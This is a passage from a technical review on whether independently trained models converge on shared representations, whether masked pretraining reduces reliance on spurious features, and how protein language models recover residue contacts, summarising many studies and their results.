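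For an idealised case, they also have a proof. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their dot product is $\log 4 + c$. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and one caption. The captions then occur together exactly as often as the images, so a text model and an image model learn the same dot products.

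The proof covers contrastive training rather than masked reconstruction, and real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The translatability theorem is similarly restricted because it assumes that both observers predict the same observables. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could itself make models converge.

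### Comparing the scores with shuffled pairs

Unrelated representations can get a high CKA score. Two sets of random vectors with 1,024 numbers each would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Chance has much less effect on neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.01 with ten neighbours, however many numbers the vectors have.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual ways of measuring similarity make large models look more alike than they are. Larger models usually have wider representations, which raises their CKA scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between any two layers, so a high score is more likely by chance when there are more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

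Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, $\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$.

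For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

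Huh and colleagues' main evidence was unaffected because it used neighbour overlap rather than CKA. But their hypothesis is about a shared representation, and two representations can have the same neighbours and still differ a great deal, as models A and C do.

### Neighbours among 15 million images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, a fairly broad group. If the collection contains only a few vehicles, a vision model and a language model will both match a car with the other vehicles. In a larger collection, the vision model may match it with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may match it with a caption about the same make of car.

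In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity between models persists as more images and captions are added. The overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

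They also tested 55 language models. The earlier trend was that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the newest models did not follow it on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, so Koepke and colleagues also used descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with length only up to 100 to 250 words. They then compared how vision and language models ranked all pairs of images by similarity. The rankings agreed only 51–58% as much as those of two good vision models. Measured with CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad differences between images, the figure was 83–92%.

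They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where only details differ, agreement on the ranking was 77–85% of the level between vision models, which is higher than for all images together.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore looks for a global measure that ignores exact distances.

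They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In model A, the links are dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–truck. In model C, dog–car replaces cat–car. The models share three of their four links, an overlap of 0.75, even though their CKA is low.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. With a moderately strict penalty, a mismatch of about 10% reduced a link's weight to 37%. Average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. The penalty could only lower the scores, but making it stricter also weakened the growth with model size. This suggests that the models are more similar in which inputs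 they group together than in how far apart they place them.

### Calibrating the best layer

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenged parts of all these studies. Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\, d_B}}{m - 1},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ measure how many dimensions the inputs effectively occupy in each layer. This differs between layers, so one layer with many effective dimensions can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the best real match is in another layer.

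Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. After calibration, the scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model appears less similar. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

Shi and colleagues calculated the correlation between CKA and the size of the language model in four families:

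| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence for a positive trend is fragile, though, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each. In BLOOMZ, scaling the features differently also reversed the trends at middle depth for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

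Shi and colleagues' reply to Koepke and colleagues is partly a matter of interpretation. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter. When Shi and colleagues increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between two language models trained from different random seeds hardly changed. Both groups find that agreement is stable when the number of neighbours grows with the collection, and that it shrinks when the test requires finer detail.

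Shi and colleagues also found that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees connect an input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, all three links shared by A and C do this. The tree results are therefore mostly another measurement of local agreement.

Both sides accept that vision and language models agree on broad neighbourhoods more often than they would by chance. The 204 pairs included masked autoencoders, so this agreement extends to models trained by reconstruction.

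Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that assumes each object has a few attributes and a model adds up a direction for each one. Two dogs share many attributes, so they are close together in any good model. Their exact distance depends on how much weight a model gives each attribute, which can vary. The theory also predicts that models agree better on inputs that were common in training. The paper found this for English words, with errors that shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency.

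The agreement may also extend to how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word or image class, the direction in a model's representation that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation approximately maps these directions from one model to another, including those for words not used to choose the rotation. Passing a rotated direction to an image generator changed the object in the picture.

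### What agreement leaves undetermined

Suppose a model enters the same internal state when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. We could say that the state represents dogs and the model sometimes makes mistakes, or equally that the state represents "dogs or badly lit horses" and the model is always right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If two models both confuse badly lit horses with dogs, they agree perfectly, but we still don't know what either model's state represents. Similarity scores measure which inputs lead to similar states, so they don't distinguish a correct response from an error that both models make.

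Many philosophers answer Fodor by looking at what a state is for. A frog's response to small moving objects may represent food because it helps the frog eat, even if the frog sometimes snaps at a pellet. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of a network uses a representation and how that use contributes to success at a task. Amnesic probing is a simple test of this kind.

The objection is strongest against the claim that models are discovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on similar useful structures. Showing that models share a human concept requires inputs on which the rival interpretations differ, such as well-lit and badly lit horses, but not an answer to every question about meaning.

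### Choosing the odd one out

Hebart and colleagues showed online workers pictures of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 1.46 million choices from 5,301 workers, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Most people would pick the candelabra over a cat and a dog, but the choice is less obvious among a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people often disagree, even the best possible predictor would match only about 67% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

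Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used these choices to test vision models. For each set of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's choice. A model's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.099). Model size and architecture also had little effect on agreement.

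The training objective mattered more, since networks with the same architecture but different objectives varied widely in how well they agreed with people. Among models trained without labels, the contrastive methods SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which also compare altered versions of an image. Jigsaw, which trains a network to fit shuffled patches together, and RotNet, which trains it to predict how far an image has been rotated, did much worse than the rest.

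Training data mattered too. Models trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections of labelled images, agreed with people substantially more than models trained on ImageNet alone. The models trained with text differ from the ImageNet models in both objective and data, so their advantage could come from either or both.

The comparison did not include a masked autoencoder, so it does not show where masked reconstruction would rank. The most similar methods it included were Jigsaw and RotNet, which also predict something about an image from the image itself. But both were poor at recognising objects in general, and masked autoencoders are much better at this.

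Some evidence suggests that masked autoencoders differ from people. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) found that these models group the patches of an image by texture and colour. People's choices, by contrast, partly reflect categories such as food and animals. But the finding about models concerns patches within one image, and a model could organise whole images differently.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks the relevant information. Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation of each representation, which improved agreement with people on new objects and on two other collections of human judgements. The model may therefore contain the distinctions that people use but give them the wrong weight. *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for videos.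 Agreement with people's similarity judgements improved when the researchers kept only 42% of the features of VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder, and 32% of those of V-JEPA 2.1, a latent-prediction model.

A stricter test removes the object names. The researcher has one table of similarities from people and another from a model, and tries to match the rows that refer to the same object. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) did this for 27 networks and the same 1,854 objects. Some models from the CLIP family, which are trained on images and captions, matched about 20% of the objects correctly, while guessing would match about one object in total. No model trained without labels or captions did better than chance.

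This test is very demanding, because a representation can group animals correctly without indicating which animal is which. The results suggest that labels and captions help models learn the finer distinctions that people make. They do not separate the effect of masked reconstruction from the effects of other ways of training without labels.

### Predicting brain activity

Most studies of brains and language models train a linear map from a model's representation to brain activity. A person reads or listens to a story in a scanner, the model processes the same story, and the researcher tests the map on new passages. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies, 22 of which took this approach. They concluded that the results support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because larger and more capable models tend to predict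 brain activity better.

However, some of the studies they cite suggest that larger models and more training data add little to predictions of brain activity. A larger model gives the linear map more numbers to work with, which could improve its predictions whatever the model has learned. When Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and architecture, larger models no longer had an advantage. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

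Brain scores also distinguish poorly between vision models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tested models with many architectures and training objectives, with and without labels, on brain recordings from people watching short videos. Very different models had similar scores. With a linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, which leaves almost no room to rank them.

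We therefore cannot tell from these scores whether masked reconstruction produces more or fewer human concepts than other objectives. The language studies include both BERT and GPT-2, but these models differ in training data and reading direction as well as objective. Huh and colleagues also cite work by Conwell and colleagues in which training data had a large effect on how well vision models matched the brain.

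### When two models share an artifact

Suppose two hospitals have scanners that differ in brightness, and each provides one chest X-ray from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient. Two models trained on such images might both place X-rays from the same hospital closest together. Counting one nearest neighbour per image, the models' overlap would be 1. A radiologist who compares the patients by disease would pair the two sick patients and the two healthy ones, so the radiologist's overlap with either model would be 0.

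The calibration that Gröger and colleagues use would not show whether two models' similarity comes from scanners or disease. Its baseline is computed by shuffling the X-rays so that the two models' representations no longer match up. This removes similarity due to scanners as well as similarity due to disease, so similarity due to scanners alone would still be far above the baseline.

Shared training data makes such cases more likely. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that large models often learn from overlapping sets of web pages, and argues that this should make their representations similar. Models trained on different samples from the same source also tend to be similar, so avoiding overlap is not enough to remove the effect. Koepke and colleagues likewise regard the broad agreement between vision and language models as "expected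 from overlapping internet data".

The test images can cause agreement too. Rahbar found with brain scans that even an untrained network can carry information about where an image came from, so a model trained at a third hospital might still group the four X-rays by brightness. A fairer test would compare models trained on independently collected data, using images in which the scanner varies independently of the disease, including scans of the same patient from both machines.

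Comparing an image model with a text model removes some artifacts, because captions don't record colour fringes or scanner brightness. It doesn't remove the effects of habits that shape both pictures and captions. If people mostly photograph dogs on grass and mention the grass in their captions, both models can learn to associate dogs with grass. Models such as CLIP add another problem, because their training pairs images with text. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) therefore excluded them from its tests and kept masked autoencoders.

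Agreement with people is stronger evidence than agreement between models, because people did not learn what a dog is from ImageNet or a collection of web pages. But brain activity can reflect simple properties of a picture, such as its brightness, so judgements like the odd-one-out choices are a more direct test of concepts. Labels and captions can also teach a model human categories, so its agreement with people doesn't show that it would have found those categories by itself. Models trained without either avoid this problem, but those are the models that failed to match people's objects above chance.

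## Do masked models rely less on spurious features?

A model's representation of a chest X-ray can encode both the scanner and the disease, and a classifier trained on this representation may use either. Here the scanner is a *spurious feature*, which the classifier can use as a shortcut, and the disease is the *core feature*, which determines the correct label.

We therefore need to ask separately whether a representation encodes the spurious feature, whether it encodes the core feature, and which of them the classifier relies on. We can answer the first two questions with probes, but the third requires test data in which the two features predict different labels.

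### Worst-group accuracy

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, made of photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training images the background usually matches the bird. The table combines the group sizes from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) with the scores of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

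| Group | Training images | Accuracy from the background alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100 |

This classifier would be right on 95% of the training images without having learned anything about birds. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, reveals the problem because it would be zero for this classifier.

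Real classifiers use both features. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied the strength of the correlation in Waterbirds. An ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.4% at a correlation of 70% to 71.3% at 95% and 30.3% at 100%, where the training images included no exceptions.

### Predicting the spurious word from its context

If hateful comments in a dataset often contain the word "woman", a classifier may learn to flag every comment with that word. Chiang (2021) argued in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* that masked training weakens this tendency, because it sometimes hides the word and makes the model predict it from the rest of the comment.

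Let $X_1$ be the spurious word, $X_2$ its context and $Y$ the label. Chiang assumes that the word predicts the label well but not perfectly, and that the context determines the label. A perfect masked model gives the hidden word the probabilities $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$. The main theorem is that this prediction is at least as informative about the label as the word is:

$$I(\Pi; Y) \geq I(X_1; Y).$$

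Once we know $\Pi$, we learn nothing more about the word from the context, because $\Pi$ already contains the word's probability in that context. The label is a function of the context, so we learn nothing more about the word from the label either. Any information the word carries about the label must therefore also be in $\Pi$.

For example, suppose half of the comments are hateful, and "woman" appears in 80% of the hateful ones and 20% of the others. Classifying comments by this word alone would be right 80% of the time. If the context affects the word's probability only through the label, the model predicts "woman" with probability 0.8 in hateful contexts and 0.2 in the others. This probability always identifies the label, even when a hateful comment doesn't contain the word.

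In one step of the proof, Chiang claims that the prediction reveals as much about the label as the context does, which isn't always true. On some topics, "woman" may be equally common in hateful and harmless comments. The model then makes the same prediction for both, so the prediction can't separate them. The theorem still holds despite this mistake, but the prediction's advantage over the word itself may be small.

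A feature also has to be easy to learn. Neural networks tend to rely on simple features and neglect complicated ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*, and a single word is much simpler than its context. Chiang shows that a linear classifier can learn from $\Pi$ about as fast as from the word, with the error in both cases shrinking in proportion to one over the number of examples. This doesn't prove that a deep network would do the same, so Chiang also trained small networks on artificial data with 500 possible contexts. When the spurious feature was most reliable, a two-layer network needed an average of 1,953 steps without pretraining, and 857 with it, to classify every case correctly. Chiang set some of the initial weights by hand so that the spurious feature and the pretrained prediction started on an equal footing.

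Chiang acknowledges two gaps between the theory and practice. First, a masked model predicts every word, and it can use the spurious word to predict the others, so those predictions may bring the spurious information back. Second, developers fine-tune the whole model on complete sentences, in which the spurious word is visible, instead of training a classifier on the predictions.

### Tests on hate speech and names

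Chiang tested whether the benefit survives fine-tuning by pretraining BERT-sized models on the training text of two tasks and varying which words the program could hide. In hate speech detection, the spurious features were harmless mentions of identity words such as "woman", "gay" and "black", and every hateful training example contained such a word. The other task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. Its spurious features were the names themselves, because a model can memorise them instead of using the context.

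The table shows what share of harmless comments containing identity words each model flagged, and each model's F1 score for finding names, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms.

| Pretraining | Harmless comments flagged (%) | F1, original names | F1, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 61.5 | 38.7 |
| Any word may be hidden | 25.1 | 74.2 | 56.5 |
| Spurious words always visible | 32.5 | 72.9 | 53.2 |
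| Equally many random words kept visible | 25.7 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| Spurious words replaced by an "unknown" symbol | 21.7 | 69.8 | 56.7 |

The fairest comparison is between keeping the spurious words visible and keeping as many random words visible, since the program hides the same number of words on average in both cases. Hiding the spurious words reduced false alarms from 32.5% to 25.7% and raised the score on new names from 53.2 to 56.5, as the theory predicts.

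But pretraining that never hid the spurious words still cut false alarms from 46.3% to 32.5%, about two thirds of the total improvement, and accounted for about four fifths of the gain on new names. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than the mechanism in the theorem. Overall accuracy on comments with identity words rose only one point, from 74.8% to 75.8%, so the pretrained model probably missed more of the hateful ones.

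### Retraining the last layer

A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the background with plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey images scored 95.5% on them. The first network had therefore learned almost as much about the birds but gave the background too much weight.

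This suggests a simple remedy:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the representation into a decision.
3. Collect a small set of examples with equally many from each group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
4. Train a new linear last layer on these examples and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this to two image datasets with a network pretrained on ImageNet labels, and to two text datasets with BERT. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, which mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do.

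| Dataset | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the classifier stops using a feature that usually predicts the correct label.

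The CivilComments result also limits what we can conclude from Chiang's theory. BERT's pretraining hides words at random, including identity words, yet after ordinary fine-tuning its worst-group accuracy was 36.5 points below its average accuracy. Masked training may have narrowed the gap, but it did not close it.

Retraining the last layer on a balanced set can only use features that the representation already contains. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on mismatched images. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. Collecting a balanced set also requires knowing the spurious feature,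 as does designing alterations to remove shared artifacts.

Which features the original last layer uses depends partly on how it was trained. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that linear classifiers trained on the same frozen Waterbirds features can differ drastically, some with higher worst-group accuracy.

### How pretraining changes what the network encodes

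Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining as a probe. They measured how well the representation encodes the core feature by training a new last layer to predict the label from balanced data, and how well it encodes the spurious feature by training another to predict that feature. They compared a pretrained BERT with a randomly initialised network of the same design, after training both on MultiNLI. All scores are worst-group accuracies.

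| Starting point | Original classifier (%) | Core feature, new last layer (%) | Negation words, new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| Pretrained BERT | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |

Pretraining made the relation between the sentences much easier to decode and the negation words somewhat harder, though a linear layer could still detect those words well. The classifier also relied less on the negation words. This fits Chiang's prediction, but the pretrained model was also trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books, so we can't attribute the difference to masking. A model pretrained on the same text by next-token prediction would be a better comparison.

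Fine-tuning contributed to both features. Before BERT had seen any MultiNLI examples, a new last layer scored only 37.4% on the relation between the sentences and 69.9% on negation.

Izmailov and colleagues compared five starting points for the same image network: random weights, pretraining on ImageNet with labels, and pretraining with three methods that need no labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Random weights did badly on Waterbirds and on satellite photographs, and somewhat worse than the others on CelebA. Pretraining with labels was best overall, but the methods without labels came close.

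Waterbirds is a poor test of what pretraining teaches about new objects. An ImageNet network never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group after researchers fitted only a new last layer. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose labels include many of the same bird species, reached 94.0%, and further training on Waterbirds raised this to just 94.3%.

Izmailov and colleagues also included masked autoencoders and BEiT, another masked image model, among the 78 models they trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA. Models with higher average accuracy generally encoded the core feature better, whether convolutional networks or transformers. But the study gives no separate scores for the masked models, so it doesn't show whether masking helps at a given level of accuracy. More recent work may not answer this question either. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding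 Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses BERT for text and a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for images, as earlier studies did.

Hiding part of an image can make the core feature harder to recover, as Izmailov and colleagues found when they covered a random block of each Waterbirds image during training with labels. They suspect that the block often hid the whole bird but rarely the whole background, which left the background as the only clue. A masked autoencoder is trained differently, but its mask could also hide a small object completely.

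Training without labels does not prevent shortcuts either. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied SimCLR, a joint-embedding method, in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*. They gave most images in each class the same type of corruption, such as a particular kind of noise. SimCLR learned these images faster than the exceptions, even without class labels. Showing it the slowly learned images more often made the representation more robust on three datasets.

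### Camera and compression traces

Some spurious features are almost invisible to people, unlike backgrounds and negation words. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether frozen image models encode how a photograph was taken and processed. They compared 47 models of three kinds: those trained on ImageNet labels, those trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, and purely visual models trained without labels (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3).

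They used linear probes to predict how each image had been processed, testing JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and interpolation method. They assigned the settings at random, so the content of an image gave no clue. The probes worked best on models trained with captions. On ImageNet photographs, their accuracy could exceed 80% for JPEG compression, which had six settings (17% by chance), and for sharpening and resizing, which had three each. Accuracy was generally lowest for the purely visual models. Interpolation method was the hardest to predict, but accuracy with the best models was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

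The other eight properties came from the camera, including its manufacturer, model, exposure, aperture and focal length. These can be related to what a photograph shows, since people often use long lenses for birds, for example. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each image, which made its subject almost impossible to recognise, and used different photographers for training and testing. Using only the remaining border, a probe identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every model trained with captions, and more than 30% with some. No purely visual model passed 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

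These traces can affect which images a model treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. Some models found the match almost every time when the other photographs in the collection were taken with a different type of camera from the query. When those photographs were taken with the same type as the query, these models' success rates could fall below 85%. All the models did worse in this second case, and those trained with captions dropped the most.

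Compression had a similar effect on nearest-neighbour classification. Accuracy fell most when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression setting and images of the right class did not. When the settings varied at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the images had the same setting. A trace in the representation can therefore do a lot of harm when it is correlated with the classes, but does little otherwise.

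### Why image models keep these traces

In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues argued in *Invisible Shortcuts* that models learn the traces because the traces help predict labels and captions. For example, in a large collection of web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

To test this explanation, they recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one. When the settings were entirely random, a probe could barely detect the compression in the trained network. As the correlation between setting and class grew, the compression became easier to detect and interfered more with recognising objects. Resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture also became easier to detect,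 so the network had learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general.

An experiment with captions gave similar results. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million web images with weak, natural or strong correlations between camera settings and topics. Models trained on the strongly correlated set were the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising objects.

These effects were much smaller with the correlations already in ImageNet. For a standard network, switching from the most helpful to the most harmful arrangement of JPEG settings changed accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Training with random colour changes, blur and greyscale, then adding a linear layer trained to hide the JPEG setting, reduced this to 0.3 points but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%. A probe could still identify the manufacturer 18.9% of the time, down from 23.8%.

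The same kinds of random alteration may explain why purely visual models reveal less about the camera. DINOv2 uses them in training, while CLIP-style models usually don't. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with them, processing traces became much harder to detect, though the effect on camera traces was less consistent. But the alterations can't be the whole explanation, because some SigLIP models, which also train with captions, reveal relatively little about compression without them.

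Neither study tested a masked autoencoder, and it is hard to predict how one would compare. It trains without labels or captions, so it can't use the traces to predict them. But it has to reconstruct pixels, and compression and exposure settings affect the whole image, so encoding their traces may help it fill in the masked parts. DINO and MoCo v3 scored low, but they learn by matching altered versions of an image, so their scores are weak evidence about masked reconstruction.

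### Masking the input of sparse autoencoders

Masking can also help researchers remove a spurious feature from a model they have already trained. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active, then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one understandable feature, but an entry for words starting with S may respond only to short words starting with S, because combining features that often occur together takes fewer active entries.

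Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to break up such combinations in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (April 2026). They gave each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "...", ran the altered text through the language model, and trained the autoencoder on the resulting numbers. The autoencoder rebuilds the numbers for the altered text and never has to restore the missing words, so this is not masked prediction.

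The experiments covered two small language models, each with four limits on the number of active entries. One test scores how well switching off entries removes a spurious feature while keeping the useful one. Masking improved this score in five of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 11.8 points, and lowered it in the other three, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

With masking, the share of variance that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell by less than one percentage point in three settings, all with 20 or 40 active entries, and rose slightly in the other five. With 20 active entries in the smaller language model, it fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. Hiding half of the tokens instead lowered it to 69.5%. Masking improved the accuracy of probes on eight datasets that differed from their training data, though probes trained on the language model's own activations still did better.

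## Proteins and cells, where the right answer can be checked

People decide what counts as a dog or a toxic comment, so any test of whether a model has found such a concept depends on human judgement. But researchers can measure a protein's shape with X-rays, so they can compare what a masked model has learned from protein sequences with a fact that doesn't rely on anyone's labels.

A protein is a chain of *residues*, each of which is one of 20 amino acids that biologists write as letters. The chain folds, bringing together residues that are far apart along it. Two residues are in *contact* if they are within about 8 ångströms (slightly less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other.

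### Why residues that touch mutate together

Suppose position 10 of a protein holds lysine (K), which is positively charged, and touches position 50, which holds glutamate (E), which is negatively charged. Their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation replaces the lysine with glutamate, the two negative charges repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation, from glutamate to lysine at position 50, restores the attraction. Among the protein's relatives in other species, we therefore find K with E and E with K, but seldom K with K or E with E.

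A masked model can use this pattern to predict a hidden position. If the two allowed pairs are equally common, hiding position 10 leaves one bit of uncertainty, and seeing position 50 removes it. A model that lowers its loss this way has learned that the two positions are related, without being given labels for which positions touch.

Biologists used the same pattern before there were protein language models. They write related proteins one below another in an *alignment*, so that each column holds one position, and look for columns that vary together. Simple correlations are misleading, because if position 10 touches 50 and 50 touches 90, then 10 and 90 are also correlated. The *Potts model* separates direct from indirect relations by giving each sequence the probability

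$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} e_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ measures how much position $i$ favours each amino acid, and the coupling $e_{ij}$ measures how compatible two amino acids are at positions $i$ and $j$. The pairs of positions with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts. Researchers often fit the couplings by pseudolikelihood, so this older method is a form of leave-one-out reconstruction, with a separate small model for each protein family.

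### The categorical Jacobian

ESM-2 is a much larger model, trained to fill in masked residues in proteins of all families. It reads one sequence at a time, without an alignment. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced a way to extract its contacts without training a probe, which they call the *categorical Jacobian*:

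1. Run the model on the sequence and record its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position.
2. Change residue $i$ to amino acid $a$, run the model again, and record how much the score for each amino acid $b$ changes at every position $j$. Call this change $J[i,a,j,b]$.
3. Repeat this for every position and every amino acid, then centre the values and make the table symmetric.
4. For each pair of positions, combine the 400 values into one number, $S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J[i,a,j,b]^2}$.
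5. Subtract the background that positions $i$ and $j$ share with all the others, and take the highest remaining values as contacts.

In a Potts model, the score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ is $h_j(b)$ plus the couplings to all the other residues. Changing residue $i$ from $a$ to $a'$ therefore shifts that score by $e_{ij}(a',b) - e_{ij}(a,b)$. After centring, the procedure returns the couplings, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly.

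Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 1,431 proteins with known structures. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% of ESM-2's pairs were real contacts, compared with 67% for a linear model similar to the Potts model. A predictor that took ESM-2's attention values as input and was trained on known contacts reached 87%.

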